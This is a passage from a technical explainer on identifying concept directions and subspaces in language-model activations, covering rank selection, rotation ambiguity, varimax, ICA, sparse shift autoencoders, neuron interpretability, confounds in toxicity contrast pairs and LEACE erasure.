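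In one test of ScreeNOT, a 500 × 500 matrix contained four signals, of sizes 4, 3, 2 and 1, in correlated noise. ScreeNOT kept three directions, the number that an exhaustive search showed gave the smallest error. The method is meant to minimise this error, and here that meant keeping fewer directions than the true rank of four.

ScreeNOT assumes that no singular value of the noise is clearly larger than the rest, so it can count outlier coordinates that vary together, or topic differences within pairs, as signal. The cap on the number of factors must also be small compared with the matrix's dimensions, or too few of the noise's singular values will remain to extrapolate from.

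Uppaal and colleagues used ScreeNOT to get a first estimate of k. They ran it on 50 pairs, layer by layer, with k capped at 10, and it mostly returned 2 or 3 and occasionally 4 or 5. These estimates are rough because 50 pairs give at most 50 singular values, and the algorithm replaced a fifth of them with extrapolated ones. The estimates may also be too low for the main experiments, which used 500 pairs, because the larger sample can reveal directions that are undetectable with 50.

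Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that ScreeNOT minimises a different loss from the one they care about. They used it only to narrow the search, then chose k by cross-validation. In the larger models they kept 10 directions, the most ScreeNOT could have returned under their cap, so ScreeNOT had little influence on that choice.

### The rank that holds the behaviour

All these rules select directions that are strong in the data, but a strong direction may be unrelated to the behaviour. For example, a rule that kept the two topic directions in GPT-2 might correctly identify strong directions in the matrix that have nothing to do with toxicity. The rules can also discard a direction that matters, because one that varies little across the pairs may still have a large effect on the output.

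Setting k too high is riskier when the extra directions are well-defined features of the text than when they are diffuse noise. Deleting a few random directions does almost nothing, as the GLOSS experiments with random subspaces showed, but deleting a strong topic direction could damage the model's knowledge of that topic. The singular values alone aren't enough to tell which kind the extra directions are.

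To find how many directions a behaviour occupies, a researcher has to intervene on the model. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, did this for in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. They gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, then a new query. Across 34 relations, they applied an SVD to the covariance between the activations at layer 30 and the correct answers. This ranks directions by how closely they track the answers, so a direction with a large variance but no relation to the task scores low. They kept enough directions to account for 98% of the sum of squared singular values, which took between 68 and 73 of the 4,096 available.

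The 98% is an arbitrary figure, so the more important part is the test that followed. Tang and colleagues ran the model on prompts with scrambled examples and replaced part of its activation with the corresponding part from a run with good examples:

| Part of the activation replaced | Accuracy (%) | Share of the gap restored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 0 |
| The 73 chosen directions | 60.5 | 78.8 |
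| The other 4,023 directions | 40.0 | 0 |
| All 4,096 directions | 65.5 | 98.1 |

With good examples and no replacement, accuracy was 66.0%. A related test measured how often the model could be made to follow a different relation from the one in its prompt. Replacing the component in the chosen subspace succeeded 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same rank and 3.3% for one estimated from an unrelated task. With no intervention, the rate was 2.5%.

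This is good evidence that the chosen subspace contains most of what these tasks require, though fewer than 73 directions might have done nearly as well. The other 4,023 directions also contribute. Replacing them alone restores none of the gap, but replacing them together with the 73 restores a further 19% of it.

For toxicity, one could raise k, the number of directions removed, one step at a time, measure toxicity and perplexity after each edit, and stop when toxicity no longer falls or perplexity starts to climb. The prompts used to choose k should be different from those used in the final evaluation, or the chosen k will look better than it is. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension at each step would show how much of the change comes simply from deleting more directions.

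### Would another sample give the same directions?

Uppaal and colleagues repeated their main experiment on GPT-2 three times with different random samples of 500 pairs. The standard deviation across runs was 0.9 percentage points for toxicity and 0.3 for perplexity, so the edit's effect is stable. A second sample also gave similar top tokens. Neither result measures how close the subspaces are, because two different subspaces could promote similar words and have similar effects.

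A more direct check is to split the pairs into two halves, estimate the direction from each, and compare the estimates. If their errors are independent, the cosine between the two estimates is roughly the square of each one's cosine with the direction that unlimited pairs of the same kind would give. For example, if the two estimates have a cosine of 0.81 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.9 with that direction. For a subspace, one would measure the angles between the two estimated subspaces instead of matching their vectors one by one, since vectors with nearly equal singular values can mix or swap places between samples.

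Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports a similar check on steering vectors. The experiments used 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, with activations from layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Braun calculated the difference of means from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets of each size, and compared each result with the vector from all 500 pairs. In most datasets, the cosine similarity between the two exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

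These cosines are slightly too high because the 500 pairs include the subset. Even if the differences were pure noise, 100 pairs out of 500 would give a cosine of √(100/500) ≈ 0.45. But the correction is small when the agreement is strong. With independent noise, a measured cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs corresponds to a cosine of about 0.87 with the direction that unlimited pairs would give. One or two hundred pairs therefore seem to be enough for a fairly stable difference of means on data like these. Finding several directions with an SVD may take more pairs, because the weakest direction has to exceed the detection threshold.

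A stable vector doesn't necessarily steer well. For each dataset, Braun also measured the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference. Where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, steering had a larger effect and pushed fewer examples the wrong way. In the six datasets hardest to steer, the differences were scattered, and some were nearly at right angles to the vector. The vectors for the more steerable datasets also stabilised with fewer pairs.

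Scattered differences may come either from noise around a single common direction or from the behaviour moving different examples in different directions. More pairs would improve the estimate in the first case, but in the second they would only give a more precise average that suits few examples. Braun favours the second kind of explanation, arguing that a single added vector is too simple to capture many behaviours. The convergence results are consistent with this. Each steering vector came from 250 pairs, by which point most should have been stable, so sampling error is unlikely to be the main reason some worked badly.

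A second predictor of success was how well the examples with and without the behaviour separated along the line between their averages. Braun measured this as the distance between the averages divided by the typical spread of each group. In the less steerable datasets, the groups overlapped along this line, but a linear classifier could often find another direction that separated them almost completely.

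Braun compared seven formats for the training data, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a pre-written answer. The formats gave noticeably different vectors for the same behaviour, but none was clearly best, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others. A vector can therefore be stable across samples of one kind of prompt and still change with a different kind. Varying the format of the training pairs, as well as their number, helps test how far a direction can be trusted.

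## Do the individual factors mean anything, or only the subspace?

Splitting the contrast pairs in half shows whether a subspace is stable, but a stable subspace can still have arbitrary axes. More data would not fix this in a factor model, because even the exact covariance matrix C does not determine the axes. A researcher who calls one factor "rudeness" and another "profanity" therefore has to justify the names with something other than C.

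### Two descriptions of one plane

Let Q be a rotation of the k factors, so that QQᵀ = I. Then

(LQ)(LQ)ᵀ = LQQᵀLᵀ = LLᵀ.

The loading matrices L and LQ therefore give the same C, with the same noise covariance Ψ. The factor values change from z to Qᵀz to compensate. These are again independent standard normal variables, so the two versions of the model give the same distribution of activations, not only the same covariances.

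Suppose that rudeness raises coordinates 1–3 of an activation by one unit, and profanity raises coordinates 4–6. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two other factors, A and B:

| Coordinates | Rudeness | Profanity | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 4–6 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The rotation doesn't change the covariance of coordinates 1 and 2 (1 before, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 after) or that of coordinates 1 and 4 (0 before, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 after). Factor A is abusive language in general, and factor B is high for friendly swearing and low for polite contempt. Both versions are sensible ways to describe a text, and a researcher who happened to find A and B could easily name them. With ten factors, the researcher would have 45 angles to choose instead of one.

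Removing the whole subspace doesn't require choosing between the two pairs of directions, because rudeness and profanity span the same plane as A and B. ProFS can therefore edit a model without anyone interpreting the singular vectors. But it still depends on the SVD's choice of vectors, because the subspace it removes is the span of the first k. GLOSS depends on them more heavily, because it scores each singular vector separately against a list of bad words. If a toxic direction and a topic direction had nearly equal singular values, the SVD could return two mixtures of them, each with a middling score.

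### Why an SVD's axes look meaningful

An SVD always returns particular axes, but it selects them using only orthogonality and sums of squares, so they need not be meaningful. In the example above, the variance is 3 in every direction in the plane, so sampling noise determines which axes the SVD returns.

The rule also fails when the true directions aren't at right angles. Suppose the loading vectors for rudeness and profanity have length one and are 60 degrees apart. The SVD's first direction lies halfway between them, with a variance of 1.5, and its second lies along their difference, with a variance of 0.5. A researcher would again find general abusiveness and a contrast between profanity and rudeness.

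The same doubt applies to the two toxic directions that Uppaal and colleagues found in GPT-2. Other axes in the same plane would have different top tokens, so the top tokens of these two don't establish that they represent two kinds of toxicity, one obscene and one milder.

### Varimax

Thurstone wanted to rotate factors until each was simple to describe, with many loadings near zero. In 1958, Henry Kaiser turned this idea into varimax, which is still the most popular rotation method. Rotation had an awkward reputation because textbooks repeated Anderson and Rubin's proof that all rotations fit the data equally well, and then recommended rotating anyway.

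Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, explain why varimax can work. They start from a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell, which implies that independent variables keep the same joint distribution after every rotation only if they are normal. Normality hardly mattered for the covariance formula, but here it is what prevents the axes from being identified. If the factors are independent and not normal, their joint distribution contains information about the axes that C lacks.

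Let sᵢⱼ be the value of factor j for text i, called its *score*. Varimax chooses the rotation that maximises

Σⱼ [ average of sᵢⱼ⁴ − (average of sᵢⱼ²)² ],

where the averages run over the texts. This is the variance of the squared scores, added up over the factors. It is large when each factor is near zero for most texts and far from zero for a few.

Suppose that rudeness is 0 in eight-ninths of the texts and otherwise equally likely to be 3 or −3, and that profanity behaves the same way independently. Each has a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of 9. A direction at angle θ to the rudeness axis has a kurtosis of

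3 + 6(cos⁴ θ + sin⁴ θ),

which is 9 on the true axes and falls to 6 halfway between them. On a scatter plot, most of the texts with any abuse lie on a cross, and varimax turns the axes until they run along its arms. For normal factors, the kurtosis is 3 at every angle and varimax has nothing to work with.

Rohe and Zeng proved that PCA followed by varimax recovers independent factors, up to order and sign, if their kurtosis is above 3, and that any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time meets this condition. So Thurstone's habit of looking for sparse factors was a check on whether the rotation meant anything, though no one realised it. Rohe and Zeng applied the method to 300,000 New York Times articles, recording which of 102,660 words each contained. Plots of the principal components showed streaks at odd angles, which varimax lined up with the axes. Because varimax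 uses fourth powers, extreme texts have a lot of influence on it, and Rohe and Zeng had first dropped 12 of the 50 components that each reflected only a few articles.

The condition on kurtosis is easy to break by accident. If a behaviour is either present or absent, and is present in a fraction p of the texts, its kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3. This exceeds 3 only if p is below about 21% or above 79%. In a balanced dataset p is one half and the kurtosis is 1. Two such behaviours, if independent, have a kurtosis of 2 halfway between their axes, so varimax selects the halfway axes, which are as far as possible from the correct ones. A researcher who collects equal numbers of rude and polite texts, and of profane and clean ones, would get A and B.

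Finding the axes can also take more data than finding the subspace. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, show that varimax fails when the number of examples is small compared with k². The number they prove sufficient grows as the kurtosis approaches 3. Constants aside, this is a mild requirement for ProFS with two or ten directions. For the 73 directions that Tang and colleagues used for in-context learning, k² is 5,329, so a few hundred texts would probably not be enough to identify the axes. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) finds the axes one at a time and analyses a model with added noise, but it also requires independent factors with a kurtosis above 3.

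Psychologists traditionally apply varimax to the loadings rather than the scores, looking for factors that each affect only a few variables. Rohe and Zeng's algorithm applies it to both. For the residual stream, the scores are the safer choice. Rotating the stream doesn't change any text's scores, but it can turn a sparse loading vector into a dense one, so looking for sparse loadings makes sense only if the individual coordinates are meaningful. Looking for sparse scores avoids that assumption and requires only that the behaviours be rare in the texts.

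### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) does not require the factors to have high kurtosis. Its main uniqueness result, given by Pierre Comon in 1994, is that the factors' directions are identifiable up to order and scale if the factors are independent and at most one of them is normal. A single normal factor is allowed because the other factors determine its direction, but two would leave a plane in which the axes could be rotated freely.

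A typical algorithm first rescales the subspace so that every direction has variance 1, which leaves only a rotation to find. It then looks for the rotation whose components have distributions as far from normal as possible. Both light and heavy tails count as departures from normality, so the algorithm can handle the balanced dataset for which varimax gave the wrong rotation.

Independence is harder to achieve, because behaviours can be correlated. For example, people who are being rude also tend to swear. If the two factors have a correlation of 0.5, ICA cannot return both of them, because its components are uncorrelated by construction. Oblique rotation lets factors correlate, but it leaves even more freedom in the choice of axes. For any invertible matrix M, the loadings LM with factor values M⁻¹z produce exactly the same activations as L with z, so the angles between the axes can change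 as well as their overall orientation. Identifying correlated factors therefore requires an assumption other than independence.

### Labels and changing conditions

Labels can identify the individual factors instead. If someone has rated every text for rudeness and for profanity, regressing the activations on both ratings gives a loading vector for each. This works even if the factors are normal or correlated, unless the two ratings are perfectly correlated. How well the names fit the factors then depends on how accurately the ratings measure rudeness and profanity.

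*Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, uses labels for a model's behaviour instead of labels for the concepts behind it. In its main example, a language model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The probability of "yes" is high for lawyers and low for painters, and for accountants it depends on whether the person is a man or a woman. This gives four groups of responses, two of which, male and female accountants, differ only in gender. The method assumes that every concept has at least one pair of groups that differ only in that concept. It learns a small set of coordinates that predict the group, while letting some examples in the paired groups differ in only one coordinate.

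In simulations with known factors, they measured success by the *mean correlation coefficient*, the average correlation between learned and true factors after the best possible matching. With two normally distributed factors and a linear mixture, their method scored 0.99. An autoencoder, which only compresses the data and reconstructs it, scored 0.76, and training it to also predict the group labels lowered this to 0.60. All three methods scored perfectly on how much information they kept about the true factors, so they had all found the plane containing the factors, but only the first had found the individual factors within it. Varimax and ICA would have failed here because the factors were normally distributed.

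The advantage was smaller when the mixture was nonlinear. With three factors and the most complicated mixture, the full method scored 0.89 and the autoencoder with prediction scored 0.86. The method also does not help with concepts that change the model's behaviour only in combination.

Another option is to compare several collections of texts, or *environments*, in which the same factors vary by different amounts. Suppose rudeness and profanity are uncorrelated in two collections. Both have a variance of 1 in the first, but in the second the variance of profanity is 4 while that of rudeness is still 1. Factors A and B are uncorrelated in the first collection but have a covariance of 1.5 in the second. Rudeness and profanity are the only pair that is uncorrelated in both, apart from changes of order, sign and scale. This method works even if the factors are normally distributed. It fails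 if both variances change in the same proportion, and it gives the wrong axes if the correlation between the factors, or the way the network encodes them, changes between collections.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

The usual way to separate rudeness from profanity is to collect one set of pairs that differ only in rudeness and another that differ only in profanity. Such pairs take a lot of work to collect, and the concepts must be known in advance. *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses pairs that differ in several unknown concepts, such as a social media post and its reply. Its *sparse shift autoencoder* is trained to explain each difference as a change in as few concepts as possible.

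For each activation difference t, an encoder r produces a short list of concept changes, and a decoder q turns the list back into a difference. Both are linear maps plus a constant. Training solves

minimise E‖t − q(r(t))‖² subject to E‖r(t)‖₀ ≤ β,

where ‖·‖₀ counts the non-zero entries and β is the average number of changes allowed per pair. The columns of the decoder's matrix are the steering vectors. Without the constraint, this would find the same subspace as an SVD and leave its axes undetermined.

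Joshi and colleagues prove that the method recovers each concept's direction, up to order and scale, under these conditions:

1. The network encodes the concepts linearly, so t = Ac, where c lists the concept changes in the pair and the columns of A are the concepts' directions.
2. The columns of A are linearly independent. There can therefore be no more varying concepts than coordinates.
3. The changes across all the pairs span every dimension of c.
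4. For any two concepts, some pairs change one but not the other, and vice versa. The sizes of the changes also vary continuously.

The encoder must also have one entry per varying concept, and β must equal the true average number of changes.

Suppose that a third of the pairs differ only in rudeness, a third only in profanity, and a third in both. On the true axes, the average number of non-zero entries per pair is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3. On the axes A and B, a change in rudeness alone has two non-zero entries, as does almost every other change, so the average is 2. The proof shows that any mixing of the concepts raises the average. The fourth condition is necessary because, if rudeness and profanity changed in every pair, the average on the true axes would also be 2, and the constraint could not distinguish them from A and B. Continuity rules out the case where rudeness and profanity often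 change by exactly equal amounts, since A alone could describe those pairs with a single entry.

Unlike ICA, the method allows concepts to be correlated. It is close to the paired factor model behind ProFS, with toxic factors that are mostly zero, but it has no noise term, and the proof relies on perfect reconstruction. In practice, Joshi and colleagues use a version that the theorem doesn't cover. It replaces the count with the sum of absolute values, which is easier to optimise, and normalises the encoder's output and the decoder's columns so that the network cannot satisfy the constraint just by shrinking its numbers.

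They tested it on final-layer activations from Llama-3.1-8B, against an autoencoder of the same shape with no sparsity constraint. In two further columns, they had first passed the activations through a random-looking dense linear map to mix the coordinates:

| What changes within pairs | With sparsity | Without | With sparsity, mixed | Without, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and gender | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
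| English to French or to German | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Shape, colour and object | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Truth of an answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

These mean correlation coefficients compare training runs that started from different random seeds. They don't compare the learned directions with the true ones, which nobody knows for Llama. The theorem predicts high agreement between runs, and such agreement rules out the free rotation that affects the baseline. It doesn't show that the axes are right, since PCA gives the same answer every time and would score 1 even if its axes were wrong. Experiments on synthetic data, where the true concepts are known, supported the same conclusions.

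The dataset of shapes, colours and objects also seems to break the theorem's second condition. Each phrase, such as "purple toroidal shoe", combines three attributes with ten possible values each, and every contrast between two values of an attribute counts as a concept, giving 135 concepts. Changing red to green is the same as changing red to blue and then blue to green. If each contrast has a fixed direction, the 45 colour contrasts therefore span at most nine dimensions, and all 135 concepts span at most 27. The agreement of 0.91 is encouraging, but the proof doesn't explain it.

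Joshi and colleagues next checked whether a learned vector moves an activation towards that of a text with one concept changed. The vectors did this more accurately when the training runs agreed better, including on new kinds of words. The team measured accuracy by cosine similarity and didn't generate text from the altered activations, so we don't yet know whether better-identified vectors change a model's behaviour more cleanly.

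### More directions than coordinates

Ordinary *sparse autoencoders* are the more common tool. They take single activations instead of differences and approximate each one as

x ≈ b + Wf,

where b is a constant vector and f is a long list of mostly zero feature values. W has one column per feature, and there are usually many more columns than coordinates. The reason for the excess is that a network may use more concepts than it has coordinates, by giving them directions that overlap slightly and seldom using many at once. This idea is called *superposition*.

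A sparse autoencoder is in effect a factor model with more factors than dimensions (k > D), so it lies far beyond Ledermann's bound, and the covariance C cannot determine the loadings W. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with independent factors of variance 1, give a variance of 1.5 in every direction in the plane. Two perpendicular directions with independent factors of variance 1.5 give the same covariance. You could tell the two cases apart only if the factors were sparse, because the data would then form three streaks in the first case and two in the second.

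Joshi and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders lose any guarantee of identifiability because of their extra directions. The sparse shift autoencoder avoids this problem by modelling only the concepts that change within pairs, which it assumes are few enough to be linearly independent. In an example from Goyal and colleagues, an autoencoder might have no feature for Einstein and instead combine features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Each feature is easy to understand, but none of them alone could be used to change how the model treats Einstein. So a feature with a clear label is not necessarily a unit that the network uses, and the absence of an autoencoder feature for some concept is not evidence that the network has no such feature.

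### Do neurons supply the axes?

If the network's own neurons were meaningful, the search would be unnecessary. Researchers long doubted that they were, because many neurons responded to apparently unrelated inputs. A well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that such mixed responses alone aren't evidence of superposition. A network could have perfectly orthogonal concept directions that don't line up with its neurons, and each neuron would then look like a mixture of concepts, just as A mixes rudeness and profanity.

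In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the mixtures mostly do not exist. On this view, the image neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata also did a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron had started with the letters "iy", then spread to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as a single idea that has grown, but others may not.

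Comparisons with earlier work need care because the models differ. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The fairer comparison is with a new sample of 500 neurons from the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports Cammarata's estimate that about 70% of these have one main meaning. The increase is still very large, but much of it comes from better tools for describing neurons and a different standard for what counts as interpretable.

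Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide firmer tests in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model on every pass, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some had several unrelated roles.

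Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

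These results are good evidence that the axes of an MLP's hidden layer are special. It is therefore reasonable to fit a factor model to the neuron values and rotate towards sparse loadings, because a factor that moves a few understandable neurons would be much easier to name. The vectors that the neurons write to the residual stream also provide directions there. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

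But these vectors are not axes for the stream. A layer typically has several times more neurons than the stream has coordinates, so the neurons' vectors overlap and can be combined in many ways to give any direction. A two-dimensional toxic subspace will usually not contain any single neuron's vector, so the neurons don't determine which axes to draw inside it. The evidence also doesn't show that the stream's own coordinates are meaningful.

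Even if a neuron has only one function, many other neurons may also share that function. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and Duan and colleagues barely reduced toxicity by switching off 500 toxic neurons. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes a related objection in the Hindustan Times article that a neuron that looks harmless by itself could be part of something harmful in combination with others. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda also thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose. If he is right, a stricter definition would lower the 90% figure, but neurons could still be better axes than random directions, which is all that a rotation method needs.

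### Scores remain uncertain

Even if the axes are fixed and L and Ψ are known exactly, a text's activation does not fully determine its factor scores. The activation has D numbers, but in the model it is the result of D noise values and k factor values. The posterior mean ẑ therefore leaves a remainder, u = z − ẑ, which is uncorrelated with the activation.

In the four-coordinate example with one factor, z = ẑ + u, where ẑ has a variance of 6/7 and u has a variance of 1/7. Another factor, ẑ − u, has the same variance as z and the same covariance with every coordinate, so the same loadings and noise variances fit it equally well. The correlation between the two factors is only 6/7 − 1/7 ≈ 0.71. If ẑ captured just half of the factor's variance, they could be uncorrelated, and no amount of activation data would show which was the real one.

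The uncertainty in the scores nearly disappears for a behaviour that moves thousands of coordinates. The variance of u falls to about 1/6,000 in the enlarged example with 4,096 coordinates, but it stays at 1/7 for a behaviour confined to three quiet coordinates, however large the network is. This uncertainty does not affect removing a direction from the weights, because the edit never uses the scores. It matters when researchers rank or flag individual texts by a narrow factor, since two texts with the same ẑ can differ in z by half a standard deviation or more.

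## What if something else changes together with the behaviour?

Subtracting within a contrast pair cancels what the two texts share and keeps every way they differ. Toxic texts usually differ from their partners in more than toxicity. They may also be more casual, or about a different topic. A difference that consistently accompanies the behaviour is a *confound*. More data averages out random noise, but it makes a confound look more certain.

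In the three worked pairs, the cleaned differences were 2, 1 and 3 on axis 2. If informality lies along axis 3 and rises by twice the toxic amount in every pair, the differences become (0, 2, 4), (0, 1, 2) and (0, 3, 6). These are all multiples of (0, 1, 2), so the SVD and the difference of means both return (0, 1, 2)/√5. The cosine between this direction and the true toxic direction is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not change it. The error lies only in naming the direction "toxicity", and we can't detect it from the paired factor model, because a loading vector of (0, 1, 2) fits the data perfectly.

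Now add independent noise of variance 1 to each of 1,024 coordinates, and let the toxic part of every difference have length 1. For the difference of means, the cosines are roughly:

| Pairs | No confound: cosine with toxicity | Confound: cosine with (0, 1, 2)/√5 | Confound: cosine with toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
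| 50,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

With 50 pairs, most of the error comes from noise and the confound hardly matters, but with 50,000 pairs the confound causes nearly all the error. The confounded signal is also √5 times as long as the toxic signal alone, so it is further above the detection threshold, and estimates from two halves of the data match with fewer pairs. Checks on sampling error would therefore make the confounded dataset look better than one without the confound.

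An edit based on this direction can also look successful if it is tested only on texts that are toxic and informal in the usual proportion, (0, 1, 2). Removing (0, 1, 2)/√5 from such a text leaves nothing. Removing it from politely worded abuse, (0, 1, 0), leaves (0, 0.8, −0.4), which still has four-fifths of the toxicity.

### What else differs in the ProFS pairs?

Uppaal and colleagues describe the non-toxic texts in their data as extracts from Wikipedia. But *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the paper that created the data, reports that the Wikipedia sentences were only prompts and that GPT-2 wrote both the toxic and non-toxic continuations. For the non-toxic continuation, GPT-2 generated the most probable token at each step. For the toxic one, a technique called PPLM steered GPT-2 towards text that a linear toxicity classifier would score highly. This produced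 24,576 pairs.

Both texts in each pair are machine-written, but the procedure creates other confounds, including predictability. The non-toxic text consists of GPT-2's own top choices, while the steering pushes the toxic text away from them. Part of the average difference in GPT-2's activations may therefore reflect how expected the text is. Adding non-toxic texts generated from GPT-2 by ordinary random sampling would help to test this.

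Style can also change together with the behaviour. Uppaal and colleagues print four pairs of texts, and in two of them the text labelled "toxic" contains no abuse. One calls an episode of a series "very good", and the other says that a netball federation is "a huge deal for the sport". All four texts labelled "toxic" express a casual opinion, and none of their partners does. Four pairs are a tiny sample, but in them casual opinion matches the label more closely than toxicity does.

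The classifier can also introduce confounds. If it responds mainly to swear words, PPLM will produce swear words, and the pairs will differ more in vocabulary than in hostility.

### Reading a signal and locating it

As in the basic factor model, the vector that best reads a signal may point in a different direction from the signal itself. In Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, the setting is brain recording, where one channel picks up a signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the disturbance:

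x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

The best reader is (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s exactly. But the signal lies along (1, 0), since raising s changes only x₁. Someone who used the reader's weights to locate the signal would conclude that it is equally strong in both channels, when x₂ contains none of it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls a variable like d a suppressor.

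When the noise is diagonal, a coordinate with no loading gets no weight in the reader, but shared noise can give it weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two groups differ only in the first channel, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best reader gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the group label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second alone.

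Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert a linear reader into a signal direction. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives the formula, which is to multiply the reader by the covariance matrix of the data. In the two-channel example, with s and d independent, this gives

C(1, −1)ᵀ = (var(s), 0)ᵀ,

which points along (1, 0), as it should.

Which vector to use depends on the task:

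- **Detection** needs the reader. Using (1, 0) would give s + d, which a loud heartbeat could swamp.
- **Steering** needs the signal direction. Adding (1, 0) raises s by 1 and leaves d alone. Adding (1, −1) raises s by 2 and also lowers d by 1.
- **Erasure** must remove the signal direction. Projecting out (1, −1) turns the activation into (d + s/2, d + s/2). The old reader now returns zero, but half the signal is present in each channel.

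Haufe and colleagues point out that a reader can work well in a brain–computer interface, but a surgeon who used the reader's weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

### Linear discriminant analysis and LEACE

*Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) is a standard way to compute a reader. Let δ be the difference between the average activations of two groups, and C_w the covariance within the groups. The reader is

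w = C_w⁻¹δ.

This is the best possible reader if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix. With more than two groups, LDA uses the leading eigenvectors of C_w⁻¹C_b, where C_b is the covariance matrix of the group averages.

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a method for erasing a concept. It rescales the activations so that every direction has variance 1 (*whitening*), finds the directions that covary with the labels, removes them and undoes the rescaling. If K is the whitening matrix and the columns of U are the left singular vectors of K times the covariance between activations and labels, LEACE deletes Px from each centred activation x, where

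P = K⁻¹UUᵀK.

For two groups, this simplifies to

P = δδᵀC⁻¹ / (δᵀC⁻¹δ).

LEACE measures the concept with LDA's reader and subtracts the result along the signal direction. The vectors C⁻¹δ and C_w⁻¹δ are parallel because the two covariance matrices differ only by a multiple of δδᵀ. In the two-channel example, LEACE subtracts Px = (s, 0), which removes the signal and leaves the disturbance intact as (d, d). Ordinary projection along (1, 0) also erases the signal, but it leaves (0, d), unnecessarily removing the disturbance from the first channel.

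LEACE makes the group averages equal, which guarantees that no linear classifier can do better than guessing on the data used to compute it. This doesn't require normally distributed data, but LEACE doesn't equalise anything else about the groups. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE during training to remove information about the background of bird photographs from one layer of an image model. A new linear classifier then scored only 0.59 at detecting the background at that layer, where 0.5 is chance, but a nonlinear one scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear classifiers could detect the background again.

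Neither LDA nor LEACE solves confounding. Both allow for disturbances that vary *within* the groups, but a confound also differs *between* them, so it enters δ. Suppose that s and the disturbance d are both one unit higher in one group, with variances of 1 and 4 inside each group. Then δ = (2, 1), and LEACE removes the mixture of the two. LDA does somewhat better. Its reader is proportional to (4, −3), which returns 4s + d, whereas reading along δ returns 2s + 3d. LDA gives d less weight because d varies so much within the groups, but d still affects the result.

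### Five estimators compared

In May 2026, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared five ways of estimating a concept's subspace. They measured four things with linear classifiers:

- *Retention* is how accurately a classifier can read the concept inside the subspace.
- *Leakage* is how accurately it can read the concept after the subspace has gone.
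- *Purity* is how badly it reads a different concept inside the subspace.
- *Interference* is how badly it reads that other concept after the removal.

A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference. The tests covered gender and profession in BERT's activations for short biographies, and speech sounds and speaker identity in HuBERT, a speech model. Separate data served for estimating the subspace, training the classifier and testing it. The table gives accuracy in per cent inside the subspace, then outside it:

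| Estimator | Gender | Profession | Speech sound | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
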